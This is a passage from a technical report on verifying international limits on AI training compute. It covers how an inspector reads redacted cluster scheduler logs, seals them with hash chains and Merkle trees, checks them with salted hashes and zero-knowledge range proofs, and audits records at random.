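The inspector can therefore look for sequential splitting with some confidence. Suppose customer C-7f3a91e2 divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into ten jobs, each on 4,096 accelerators for about a week. If all ten have the same account code, the inspector can easily add them up. If the customer uses ten accounts, the codes no longer help, but the inspector can still see a series of jobs of identical size, each beginning soon after the previous one ends. Unrelated jobs will sometimes fit this pattern, since a waiting job often starts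 when another frees its nodes. But so few jobs use 4,096 accelerators that the inspector could ask the operator about each match.

Disaggregated training is much harder to find because the pieces may be small and the essential evidence is the traffic between them. The "all other jobs" line in September's account contains 4,824,000 accelerator-hours, enough for about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who checked only the largest jobs could therefore miss more than two-thirds of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

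A customer's total can also overstate its largest run. C-7f3a91e2 used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in September, counting job 48213 and the 20-day job. The second job may have continued training the first job's model or started a new one, and the log would not show which. This doesn't yet matter for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because the combined figure is below it. If the customer used another 2.1 million accelerator-hours, the inspector would have to ask the operator for evidence that the jobs were separate.

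### Training or inference?

If an agreement limits training but not inference, the inspector needs to know which of the large jobs were training. Job sizes and durations provide some clues and shorten the list. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on a GPU cluster, 95 percent of the jobs requested a single GPU, but jobs with several GPUs or nodes took a disproportionate share of the GPU time. Konishi and colleagues observed the same pattern on their 800 H100s, which were dedicated to a single language-model project. Most of their jobs were small, but a few large ones used most of the GPU time.

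The example facility can run at most 16 jobs a month of at least 10^24 FLOP each at 40 percent utilisation. An inspector could discuss all of them with the operator in a few days.

A large training job typically holds a fixed number of accelerators for days or weeks, while an inference service tends to grow and shrink with demand. The 20-day job therefore looks like training, and the service that varies between 256 and 1,024 accelerators looks like inference.

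These signs are unreliable even when nobody is cheating. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a service with more than 10,000 GPUs that runs open models for AI agents. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level, but GPU power stayed at 80 percent, so a large, steady load can be inference. Request counts are also a poor guide to size. Two models on the service each received about 9 percent of the requests, but one typically took up more than 13 times as much GPU capacity as the other.

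Some work also falls between the two categories. Konishi and colleagues' cluster had to support training jobs on 32 nodes and data generation on as many as 100 nodes, the entire cluster. Generating data is inference, although its purpose may be to train another model. So the largest job in a log might be an important part of developing a model without being a training job.

The mix of jobs also changes during a project. Konishi and colleagues saw resource use move from large jobs to medium-sized ones as initial training gave way to repeated refinement. An inspector who saw the large jobs disappear might wrongly conclude that development had stopped.

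Scher and Thiergart point out that a state trying to hide its training could accept a 20 percent slowdown to make it resemble inference. Hiding a large run from the scheduler log might not require any slowdown. A developer could submit a 4,096-accelerator run as 512 separate eight-accelerator jobs, start them at slightly different times, and let them connect to one another over the network. To catch this, the inspector needs physical evidence, such as measurements of supply current. Kimpson (2026) used these measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* to detect training hidden within declared inference.

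Inspectors can best use size and duration to decide which jobs to ask about. When the operator says that a large job was inference, they should treat the answer as a declaration that still needs checking.

### Rules about size and rules about content

An account of accelerator-hours is almost useless for checking a rule that forbids training on certain data about pathogens, or one that requires every powerful model to pass a safety test before release. A permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same accelerators for the same number of days, so even a perfect division of the month's hours into training and inference would not distinguish them. An inspector would need evidence about individual workloads, including the data and the models themselves. If most of the rules that matter are of this kind, coarse totals may not be worth collecting.

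Some rules set a compute limit that depends on the training data. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting limit for training runs at 10^26 FLOP, but at only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^23 FLOP is about 70,000 accelerator-hours. The example facility could run as many as 168 jobs of that size in a month, and the inspector could not tell from the redacted log which limit applied to any of them.

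For simpler rules, though, this accounting works well. A limit on how much computation each customer may use applies directly to the totals the inspector calculates. A ban on training runs above a certain size requires the inspector to find large jobs and show that the remaining hours are too few for another one. Baker and colleagues note that some narrow rules require even less. To verify a cap on how much computing power a party owns, an inspector can ignore how the party uses its clusters and focus on finding undeclared ones.

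These rules are crude, which is partly why states might agree to them. Scher and Thiergart think restricting large training runs could be politically and technically easier than requiring every frontier project to demonstrate its safety. But they expect the size of a training run to become a worse measure of danger as developers learn to do more with less computation and as more of the risk comes from work on existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. An inspector with a perfect account of every cluster could help with the first condition but couldn't check the second.

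A temporary pause on large training runs is probably the most favourable case, because it might last only a few months, giving a small residual less time to accumulate. At the example facility, a 3 percent residual over six months would come to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. That is less than a third of a 10^25 FLOP limit, but three times the limit in the proposed treaty.

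## Sealing the log as it is written

The accounts depend on records that the operator controls. If customer C-7f3a91e2's 20-day job broke a limit, an administrator could change its size from 8,192 accelerators to 4,096 and invent a few hundred small jobs to account for the other 1,966,080 accelerator-hours. The totals would still match the facility's capacity. Slurm allows some edits to stored records, and anyone who controls the database server can make the others. An ordinary export therefore shows only what the database contained on the day it was made.

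An operator can always alter files on its own machines, so Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, try to make every alteration detectable. They assume that the party writing the log is completely untrusted and that at least one honest auditor checks it. Commercial log protection often requires more trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the integrity checks on Amazon's cloud logs rely on Amazon being honest, which doesn't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

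The operator of a scheduler log can regularly send the inspector a commitment to everything recorded so far. If the operator later changes one of those records, the log will no longer match the commitment. A log protected this way is called a sealed log.

### Three ways to seal a log

The simplest is a hash chain, in which each hash covers a record and the hash before it. Take three records: job 48213 starts on 4,096 accelerators (r1), a small job starts (r2), and job 48213 ends (r3). The operator calculates

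h1 = H(r1), h2 = H(h1 ‖ r2), h3 = H(h2 ‖ r3)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The operator sends h3 to the inspector. If an administrator later changes 4,096 to 2,048 in r1, all three hashes change, and the new h3 doesn't match the inspector's copy. Without that copy the chain would be worthless, because the operator could recalculate it in an instant.

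Hash chains are inefficient for checking single records. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one random event is in a chain of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data.

Another method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate. The keyed hash that produces the pseudonyms is one example. To protect a log, the program replaces the key after every record and erases the old one. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, keep a running tag T, a key K and a secret state S. For each record M, the program calculates

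T′ = T ⊕ G(K, M), K′ = F(S, 1), S′ = F(S, 0)

and overwrites the old values with the new ones. F and G are keyed functions whose output looks random, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. An auditor who knows the first K and S can repeat the calculation and compare the final tags. A hacker who breaks in after record 1,000 finds only the key for record 1,001 and can't work backwards to forge the earlier tags. This property is called forward integrity.

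Sealing the log as it is written protects an honest operator against hackers, but gives the inspector little protection against the operator. The first key has to be on the operator's machine, and an operator who copies it can forge the whole log. Zhao and colleagues assume the machine is trustworthy until someone attacks it.

The third method, a Merkle tree, suits an inspection best. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the version used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. With seven records, the tree looks like this:

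```
             root
          /         \
      k                 l
    /   \            /     \
  g       h       i         \
 / \     / \     / \         \
a   b   c   d   e   f         j
r1  r2  r3  r4  r5  r6        r7
```

Each letter in the row above the records is the hash of one record. Each letter higher up is the hash of the two below it, so g = H(a ‖ b), and the root is H(k ‖ l). The standard also adds a marker before hashing so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The operator sends the inspector the 32-byte root.

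An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. To prove that r4 is there, the operator supplies r4 and the hashes c, g and l. The inspector hashes r4 to get d, then c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. If the result matches the root received earlier, r4 is in the log and unaltered. The inspector sees none of the other records. For a log of a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes (640 bytes), since 2^20 is just over a million.

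A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one. When the log had four records, its root was k. After seven records, the operator supplies l, and the inspector hashes k with l to get the new root, which proves that the first four records haven't changed. Going from three records to seven takes four hashes (c, d, g and l) because the old log ended partway through a pair. For a million records, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

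### What to seal, and how often

If the operator sealed only finished jobs, it would have 20 days to decide what to write about the 20-day job. It should instead seal each of these events as it happens:

- the start of a job, with the nodes it holds
- a suspension, a change of size or a restart
- the end of a job, with the reason
- a node joining, leaving, failing or returning to service
- any administrative change to an earlier record

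The operator should also seal a daily snapshot of every node's state. This fixes which nodes the operator has reported as idle, so if a power reading later shows that an "idle" node was under heavy load, the operator can't invent a job to explain it. Each field in a record should have its own commitment so that the operator can later disclose some fields and withhold others.

The operator can rewrite log entries until it sends the root that covers them. With one root an hour, it could rewrite the whole facility's last hour, or 16,384 accelerator-hours. A root every five minutes reduces that to about 1,365, and a month of these roots takes up only 276 kilobytes, plus signatures and proofs. The inspector should request a consistency proof with each root, since Crosby and Wallach warn that a log writer can safely tamper with anything it knows nobody will audit.

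The operator should send roots on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened. A missing root is then a warning, and the timing reveals nothing about the jobs. The number of records in the tree still reveals how busy the scheduler was, but the operator can add blank records to disguise this.

*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) proposes a more continuous arrangement for smart devices. Each device sends the hash and time of every event to a trusted notary, which builds a tree from them once an hour. The notary keeps about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, enough to locate any later tampering to within a second. However, if the inspector were the notary, it could see the timing of the cluster's events as they happen, which is more than it needs to know.

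Operators may also worry that the connection to the inspector will carry more than roots. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses this problem for network traffic with a passive splitter on the optical fibre. The splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that leaves, and a device the operator controls evens out the timing so that nobody can signal through delays. The same arrangement would work for a scheduler log, at a tiny fraction of the data rate.

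### Agreeing on time

Both sides can use their own clocks to record when each root arrives. Koisser and Sadeghi require the clocks to agree only to within seconds, which is also precise enough here.

The inspector can then check that the time in each record falls between the arrival of the previous root and the arrival of the first root that covers the record, give or take ten seconds. If a record first appears under the 14:05 root but has a start time of 09:00, the operator wrote it late and has to explain why.

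Independent timestamping services could settle disputes about the clocks. But *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that such services rely on a designated authority, and two rival states might struggle to agree on one.

### Who signs

The operator should sign every root with a private key so that it can't later deny having sent that root. The central scheduler is the obvious place to sign them because it handles every job and can put all the events in one order.

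A small program on each node could also sign a record whenever a job starts or ends there. To make job 48213 appear to have used 256 nodes instead of 512, a corrupt administrator would then have to falsify the scheduler's record and the records of 256 nodes. But this is little defence against an operator that cheats as a matter of policy, since it controls all 2,048 nodes. Using both kinds of signature is still worthwhile, partly because it exposes accidental faults, such as a job still running on a node that the scheduler lists as idle.

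A customer is a more independent witness. In Koisser and Sadeghi's scheme, the other party to an interaction can get a receipt proving that the log includes it. A cloud customer could keep a receipt for each job and produce it if the operator later left the job out. Receipts don't help if the customer is helping to hide the job, or if the operator is running its own job.

### Signing in attested hardware

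The operator could run the signing program inside a protected chip or a protected part of a processor that holds the key and issues an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running. If the hardware works as intended, an administrator can't copy the key or substitute a program that rewrites old records. The hardware would also make evolving keys more useful, because the operator could no longer copy the first key.

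*EmLog* (2017) describes early work that kept a log's first key in a Java iButton, a small piece of trusted hardware, and later systems that used security chips or protected areas of AMD and Intel processors. In *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023), Abela, Colombo and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the entire machine except for a hardware security module, a separate device that protects keys. They are wary of protected areas inside ordinary processors because researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on Intel, AMD and Arm versions. The protected program shares circuits with everything else on the processor, which gives an attacker more ways to reach it.

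Rival states also have to settle who makes the chip. The operator may fear that a chip supplied by the inspector leaks job records, and the inspector may fear that one supplied by the operator contains a hidden way to forge them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for verifying chips during design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could, for example, slightly alter the doping of the silicon or substitute an entire die, and nobody could patch either change after installation.

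A Merkle log doesn't need a trusted chip. Once the inspector has the root, the operator can't find a different set of records that produces it, no matter who made the computer. A trusted chip would also seal a false record the same way it seals a true one. An agreement between rivals shouldn't depend on attested hardware, though it could help an operator guard against its own staff.

### Can sealing keep up?

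Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a system that seals records of programs' requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. These requests are far more frequent than job events. The researchers tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, running seven demanding workloads 30 times each. Nitro lost between 0 and 2.2 percent of the log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier sealed logging system, lost between 31 and 98 percent. With the settings they chose, Nitro's average processing overhead stayed below 32 percent. QuickLog2's overhead ranged from 16 to 895 percent.

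In tests of two kinds of staged log tampering, repeated 20 times, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the records that were still intact.

Merkle trees are fast enough too. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 records a second, using less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. Koisser and Sadeghi's notary processed about 700,000 records a second on a single server.

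Nobody appears to have published a test on a job scheduler, but the scheduler's event rate should be far below these limits. The jobs that Hu and colleagues counted in Helios averaged about one every five seconds, on 39 percent as many accelerators as the example facility has. If each job produced ten events and the example facility had the same job rate per accelerator, its scheduler would produce five or six events a second. The 2009 prototype could handle about 300 times that rate. Even if 16,384 single-accelerator jobs ended at once and another 16,384 replaced them, the prototype would catch up in about 19 seconds.

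Because the rate is so low, the scheduler can wait until each event is in the tree before starting the job. Zhao and colleagues reject such waiting for system requests because it slows the machine too much, but nobody would notice a delay of a few milliseconds in a job that runs for hours. Waiting would also avoid lost records. In a log of a million events, a loss of 2 percent would leave 20,000 gaps that the inspector couldn't tell from deliberate omissions.

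### How tampering shows

Suppose the operator deletes the last three days of September. The inspector's final root for the month covers a million records, but the operator can produce only 900,000, so the operator can't rebuild the root. Logs that rely on MACs can be more vulnerable to this attack. KennyLoggings, an earlier system that Zhao and colleagues analysed, stored every tag unencrypted, so an attacker could delete the latest records and restore an old tag that matched the remaining records. Nitro encrypts its stored tags to prevent this.

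An operator could instead stop sending roots and blame a network fault. A one-day gap would leave up to 393,216 accelerator-hours unsealed, more than the September residual. The agreement should therefore treat hours in such a gap as unexplained unless the operator has other evidence for them.

The operator might also keep two logs, one showing its own government a job on 4,096 accelerators and the other showing the foreign inspector the same job on 2,048. Each log would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency has this weakness and leave the remedy outside their standard. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for checking who has looked at people's phone or medical records, in which users and auditors compare the roots they have received. If the log server has signed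 two conflicting roots, the signatures are proof of cheating. Inspectors, regulators and customers could compare roots in the same way without revealing anything about the jobs. A lone inspector with nobody to compare roots with could miss a second log.

Sealing can't reveal a job that never entered the log. The job's nodes will appear in the accounts as idle or out of service, and only evidence from outside the log, such as a customer's receipt or a power reading, will show that they were busy.

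Someone could also alter a record before the operator seals it. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that exploit even the short delay between an event and its entry in the log. At the example facility, the scheduler should add events directly to the tree rather than through the accounting database, where administrators could edit them first. A record changed before sealing might still conflict with the nodes' signed records. If the operator has modified the scheduler to write false records from the start, the sealed log will preserve them, and the inspector will have to check the log against the hardware.

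### Corrections and deletions

Honest operators sometimes need to correct a record. For example, if the scheduler crashes, it may not record the end of a job until hours later. The operator should leave the original record unchanged and add a new one that identifies the original, gives the right value and explains the mistake. The inspector can then use the corrected figure while keeping both versions.

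Corrections need limits, or they would become a permitted way to falsify the log. The agreement could allow seven days for routine corrections and require supporting evidence for any that remove many accelerator-hours. Halving the size of job 48213's first run, for instance, would remove 206,848 accelerator-hours. The inspector should also add up the corrections. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so if nearly all the corrections make large jobs smaller, the inspector should ask why.

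Operators will eventually want to delete old records. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree whose hashes also cover attributes of the records, such as an expiry date. An operator could use this tree to delete expired records and prove that no others had been deleted.

### Records from before sealing began

A seal shows only that a log hasn't changed since it was sealed. If an operator first seals its September log on October 15, an administrator could have spent the previous two weeks rewriting it, and the inspector couldn't tell from the seal.

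This is a serious limitation for a first inspection. An inspector looking for a violation spread over six months will probably have no sealed records from that period. A job already running when sealing begins will have both unsealed and sealed records. If sealing started halfway through the 20-day job, the figure for the first 1,966,080 accelerator-hours would depend on the operator's word, and the figure for the remainder would come from sealed records. The accounts should list the two figures separately.

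The operator should still seal the whole existing database and its archives on the first day. This won't undo earlier falsification, but it will stop the operator from changing old records to fit the inspector's questions. The inspector can then compare the sealed records with copies outside the operator's control, such as bills that customers have paid and tenants' own scheduler logs. Where no such copies exist, the old log is no stronger as evidence than a detailed declaration by the operator.

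Operators can start sealing their logs before an agreement is in place. Laurie and colleagues note that their method could log any kind of data. An operator could publish a root every day without revealing its jobs. A company that began in January could offer six months of sealed records to an inspector who arrived in July.

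## Checking a redacted copy against the sealed log

At the end of September, the inspector has a root that covers every record in the month's log. The operator then hands over a redacted copy, which the inspector has to check against the root. An ordinary digital signature won't help, because it is valid only for the exact text the operator signed, and removing even one name changes that text. *A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* (Tezuka, Su and Tanaka, 2022) describes the same problem for governments that must remove personal details from signed documents before releasing them. A single hash of the whole record fails too, because the inspector would need the whole record to recompute it.

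### One record with ten fields

The simplest remedy is to hash each field separately. Take the record that the scheduler seals when the first run of job 48213 ends, cut down to ten fields:

| Field | Sealed value | What the inspector receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job number | 48213 | Value and salt |
| 2. Start | 2026-09-01, 08:00 | Value and salt |
| 3. End | 2026-09-05, 13:00 | Value and salt |
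| 4. GPUs | 4,096 | Value and salt |
| 5. Account code | C-7f3a91e2 | Value and salt |
| 6. Account | cust-017 | Hash |
| 7. User | mlindqvist | Hash |
| 8. Job name | nl-pretrain-v3 | Hash |
| 9. Command line | sbatch --nodes=512 pretrain.sh | Hash |
| 10. Working directory | /projects/cust-017/nl-v3 | Hash |

A salt is the random number mixed into each commitment to prevent guessing. The check has four steps:

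1. The scheduler hashes each field with its name and its own salt. For the GPUs, h4 = H(salt4 ‖ "GPUs" ‖ 4,096).
2. It hashes the ten results together to get c = H(h1 ‖ h2 ‖ … ‖ h10). This is the commitment to the record, and it goes into the Merkle tree.
3. When the inspection begins, the operator hands over five values with their salts, and the five hashes of the hidden fields.
4. The inspector hashes the five values, puts the results in order with the other five hashes, and calculates c. After doing this for every record, the inspector can rebuild the whole tree and compare its root with the one received in September.

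If the operator changes 4,096 to 2,048 in the copy, h4 changes, which changes c and then the root. The five salts and five hashes take 240 bytes, so a million such records would add 240 megabytes of data.

Fett, Yasuda and Campbell turned this method into an internet standard for digital credentials in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*. They recommend a new 128-bit salt for every field. Mobile driving licences work similarly, according to *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026), in that the person checking a licence sees only hashes of the details the driver withholds. But a public authority signs a driving licence, whereas a cluster operator would sign its own records, so the inspector has to rely on the root received earlier.

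Small differences in formatting can make an honest copy fail the check. The texts "4096" and "4,096" have different hashes, and a database might export either. Fett and colleagues avoid this by hashing the exact text the credential holder will later send. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead converts each record to a standard format with fixed rules for numbers and field order. Either method would work for a scheduler log, as long as the operator keeps the sealed text instead of recreating it from the accounting database.

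The redacted copy also contains values that Slurm never recorded, such as the account code and the submission time rounded to the day. A hash of the account name "cust-017" can't be used to check the code "C-7f3a91e2" that replaces it. The scheduler should therefore add the codes and rounded values to each record before sealing it, so the two sides have to agree on the redaction plan before the period begins. Sealing the code stops the operator from changing it later. To check that the operator assigned it correctly, a jointly controlled machine could open the real account names in a few records and test them against the key that the operator committed to.

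Salted hashes can create a new leak if several inspectors receive different copies. If one copy includes account codes and another includes node lists, the inspectors could use the identical hashes to match the records and combine what they know. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) raises the same objection to a design for the European digital identity wallet. The operator should run its leakage test on all the copies together.

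The operator also has to either keep the salts, which would take up 160 megabytes for ten million fields, or derive them from one master secret. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives encryption keys this way. The master secret produces a key for each batch of events, and the batch key produces one for each event. An auditor investigating three events receives three keys and can't calculate any others. But if a court forced the operator to hand over a batch key, the auditor could decrypt the whole batch.

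### Redactable signatures

Cryptographers have also designed signatures that remain valid after redaction. In a redactable signature scheme, a signer signs the record, a redactor removes parts of it and adjusts the signature without the signer's secret key, and a verifier checks the result. Tezuka and colleagues list three security properties:

- Unforgeability: without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature on anything except a signed record or a redacted version of one.
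- Privacy: the verifier can't learn anything about the removed parts from what is left.
- Transparency: the verifier can't tell whether anyone has redacted the record.

A redaction scheme is called transparent if it hides the fact that anything was removed, which is almost the opposite of the word's everyday meaning. An inspector should refuse such a scheme. If the operator could remove a job's reservation field without a trace, the inspector would conclude that the job had used no reserved machines. Salted hashes aren't transparent, because every hidden field leaves a hash behind.

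A withheld field can still reveal information. For example, if a "failed node" field appears only when a node has failed, its presence reveals the failure even when its value is hidden. Giving every record the same fields, and sealing the word "none" in the empty ones, prevents this. Fett and colleagues allow decoy hashes, which correspond to no field, to disguise how many details a credential contains. Decoys would be a nuisance in a log because the inspector couldn't distinguish them from withheld fields.

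Some of these schemes have features that would suit an inspection. With disclosure control, the signer can mark parts that nobody may remove, such as the GPU count and the start and end times. In Tezuka and colleagues' proposed scheme, several redactors each choose parts to remove, and a part is removed only if enough of them choose it. An operator, a customer and a treaty body could use this scheme to decide what is secret, with two votes needed to hide a field. The scheme allows only one round of redaction for each signature.

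For a first inspection, salted hashes are enough. The inspector can enforce disclosure control by rejecting any record with a hidden GPU count. Salted hashes also take little compute. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) compares them with a scheme that, like a redactable signature, lets the holder derive a shorter credential that keeps the issuer's signature. Issuing a credential took 0.147 milliseconds with salted hashes and 3.367 milliseconds with the other scheme.

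### Showing that no row is missing

Every row in the copy could be genuine and the copy could still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and a sealed scheduler log can't reveal a job that never entered it either. But the operator can at least show that the copy contains every row that it sealed:

- The scheduler writes a row number into each record before sealing it.
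- The operator signs the total number of rows together with each root.
- When the operator hides a whole row, its number and its hashes stay in the copy.

Suppose the 20-day job ends at row 612,044 of a million. If the operator drops that row, the row numbers jump from 612,043 to 612,045. Renumbering the 387,956 later rows would change their hashes, and the root would no longer match. If the operator removes rows from the end, the count will be too low.

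The inspector should also match up each job's rows. Every start should have a matching end, unless the job was still running when the month closed. An end without a start would suggest that the scheduler failed to record the start, or that someone stopped it from doing so.

Ordinary software for reading credentials could undo this work. Under the standard, a hidden item in a list leaves a placeholder, but the software drops the placeholder from its output. A list of three nationalities, one of them hidden, comes out as a list of two. An inspector who read a scheduler log this way would get a table with no sign of the hidden rows, so the inspection software has to keep the placeholders.

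An operator may add blank records to disguise how busy its scheduler is, but an inspector cannot tell them apart from fully hidden jobs. The operator should therefore disclose a field that marks each blank record as blank. Hiding a real job's row gains the operator nothing in the accounts anyway, because the job's hours would then count as unexplained.

Missing rows are harder to notice if the inspector receives only totals. *VeriTS* (2026) addresses this for databases by storing authenticated subtotals in a tree, so that a user can check the sum of a series of records without receiving all of them. For a series of 2,000 records, the proof is a few kilobytes. Its tests include forgeries that remove a whole branch and reduce the sum to match, as an operator might do to leave out one customer's jobs.

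### Proving totals without showing job sizes

The five disclosed fields include the job's size and dates, which a well-informed inspector can use to estimate the size of a model. An operator could hide the job's size and dates too and still prove facts about them.

The method starts with a Pedersen commitment, whose definition and uses Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, explains. To commit to a value v, the operator chooses a random number r and calculates

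C = vG + rH

where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows how they are related. Any value of v could produce the same C with a suitable r, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal v. To open C as a different value, the operator would have to work out how G and H are related, which is believed to be infeasible on today's computers.

Unlike hashes, these commitments can be added. Customer C-7f3a91e2 had three runs in September, of 413,696, 569,344 and 3,932,160 accelerator-hours. The operator commits to each as C1, C2 and C3. To prove that they total 4,915,200, it reveals that figure and R, the sum of the three random numbers. The inspector checks that

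C1 + C2 + C3 = 4,915,200 G + R H

and learns nothing about the individual runs beyond what the total implies.

A dishonest operator could cancel out the 20-day job by inventing a job of −3,932,160 accelerator-hours. The operator therefore has to supply a range proof for each commitment. This is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that shows a hidden number lies between 0 and some maximum.

Range proofs can also show that a customer did not exceed a compute threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP is about 7,020,000 accelerator-hours. The inspector subtracts the customer's combined commitment from 7,020,000 G, which gives a commitment to the unused allowance, here 2,104,800 accelerator-hours. The operator then proves that both the total and the allowance are in range, without revealing either. If the customer had used 8 million accelerator-hours, the allowance would be negative and the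 operator couldn't produce the proof.

The operator could do the same for each job, using a lower threshold such as 702,000 accelerator-hours (10^24 FLOP). Runs with the same job number should count together, since job 48213 would otherwise pass as two smaller jobs. The inspector would then learn which jobs exceeded the threshold but nothing else about job sizes, and could ask the operator about those jobs.

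The operator has to show that the hidden accelerator-hours match the start and end times in the sealed log. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses a method that would also work here, although the paper is about proving that a person wrote a text. Subtracting a commitment to one time from a commitment to a later time gives a commitment to the interval between them. If the operator discloses that a job had 4,096 accelerators, the inspector can multiply the interval's commitment by 4,096 to get a commitment to the job's accelerator-hours. If the operator hides the number of accelerators too, it must also prove that it multiplied correctly.

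Cryptocurrency exchanges already publish similar proofs, called "proofs of liabilities", which show that their customers' hidden balances add up to no more than a stated total. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes a serious weakness in them. An exchange that can't pay all its customers persuades one of them to let it record their balance as zero. The total falls, all the proofs still succeed, and the only person who could object has agreed to keep quiet. An operator and a customer could understate a training run in the same way.

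Mohamed and Karame's remedy is to require each customer to sign every change to their balance. Alice could still help the exchange, but she would have to sign away her claim to the money. This would be a much weaker deterrent in a data center, because a customer who signs a false job size has already used the accelerators. But the inspector knows the facility's capacity, and the exchange's auditor has no equivalent figure. If the operator understates the 20-day job by 3 million accelerator-hours, it has to explain how those hours were used.

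Gopalakrishna points out that a proof concerns only the committed value, which may differ from the true one. His partial remedy is to read the value and produce the proof in attested hardware. He tested this with a simulated hardware authority. He acknowledges that this approach wouldn't show whether the hardware had received the right data.

Hiding job sizes and times would also make it much harder for the inspector to find odd patterns, so a supervised reading room is still the better choice for a first inspection. Proofs of totals would be more useful for outsiders who aren't allowed into that room. For example, the operator could prove to every party to an agreement that no customer had exceeded the limit.

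### What the proofs cost

The table takes published timings and scales them up to 100,000 jobs. The tests used different computers, so only the large differences matter.

| Check | Reported by | Published time | Time for 100,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes | *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* | 0.147 ms per credential | 15 seconds |
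| Signature that survives redaction | *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* | 3.367 ms per credential | 6 minutes |
| 32-bit range proof | Gopalakrishna | 6.2 ms per proof | 10 minutes |
| Proof of total balances at Binance, an exchange | Mohamed and Karame | 1 minute per 700 users | 2.4 hours |
| Notus, an academic design for exchanges | Mohamed and Karame | 180 seconds per 2,000 users | 2.5 hours |

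None of these times is a serious obstacle for a monthly inspection. Gopalakrishna's range proofs are 608 bytes each and take about a millisecond to check, so an inspector could check 100,000 of them in under two minutes. Operators can also combine proofs, which reduces the size of sixteen 64-bit proofs from 10,752 bytes to 928. Mohamed and Karame's own design processed 369 updated balances a second. At that rate, 100,000 jobs would take less than five minutes.

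The choice of proof system may matter more than its speed. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) compares three systems for hiding a detail in a photo's history while proving a statement about it. Groth16 had the smallest proofs, at 256 bytes, but every kind of statement needs a new "trusted setup", in which participants generate secret numbers and then destroy them. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs. PLONK's proofs were 768 bytes, but one setup works for many kinds of statement. Bulletproofs, which Gopalakrishna uses, needs no setup, but its proofs were 1,056 bytes and took about 1.5 seconds to check.

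Rival states would probably prefer to avoid a trusted setup, so Bulletproofs are the natural choice for simple sums and thresholds. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would let an operator forge them, though it couldn't reveal the values inside old Pedersen commitments. *zk-DEAP* (2026) compares Bulletproofs with STARKs, which should resist quantum attacks. The STARK proofs were about 20 times as large, at 18,803 bytes, and took about the same time to check.

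### Opening records at random

All of these methods compare the redacted copy with the sealed log, so they can't detect a false record that the operator sealed in the first place. To look for false records, the inspector can choose some at random and ask for evidence that they are true:

1. The operator seals the month's log and hands over the redacted copy.
2. The operator and the inspector each choose a random number and send the other a commitment to it.
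3. Both reveal their numbers, check them against the commitments, and combine them bit by bit.
4. An agreed program uses the result to select records.
5. The operator opens whichever hidden fields the check requires and supplies evidence from outside the log, such as a paid bill or a power reading.
6. The inspector compares the opened fields with their hashes, and the evidence with the record.

The exchange of random numbers comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which uses the numbers to overwrite parts of network traffic that could otherwise carry hidden messages. The result is random even if only one side chose its number honestly. An operator that could influence the selection would steer the inspector away from false records. An inspector who could choose freely could claim to be selecting at random while picking the customers whose secrets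 were most valuable.

A public source of random numbers is an alternative. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for checking whether a company trained a model as agreed, and describes using the first number that a public service publishes after the company seals its records. Both sides would then have to trust that service. In their tests on real training, Xia and colleagues used locally generated numbers instead.

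The records to be checked have to be selected after the log is sealed, or the operator could make sure that only those records were true. Mohamed and Karame report a related mistake in earlier studies of exchanges, which argued that a proof of liabilities would be safe if as few as 0.05 percent of customers checked their balances. Those studies assumed that customers checked at random, but an exchange that can predict who will check can falsify everyone else's balance.

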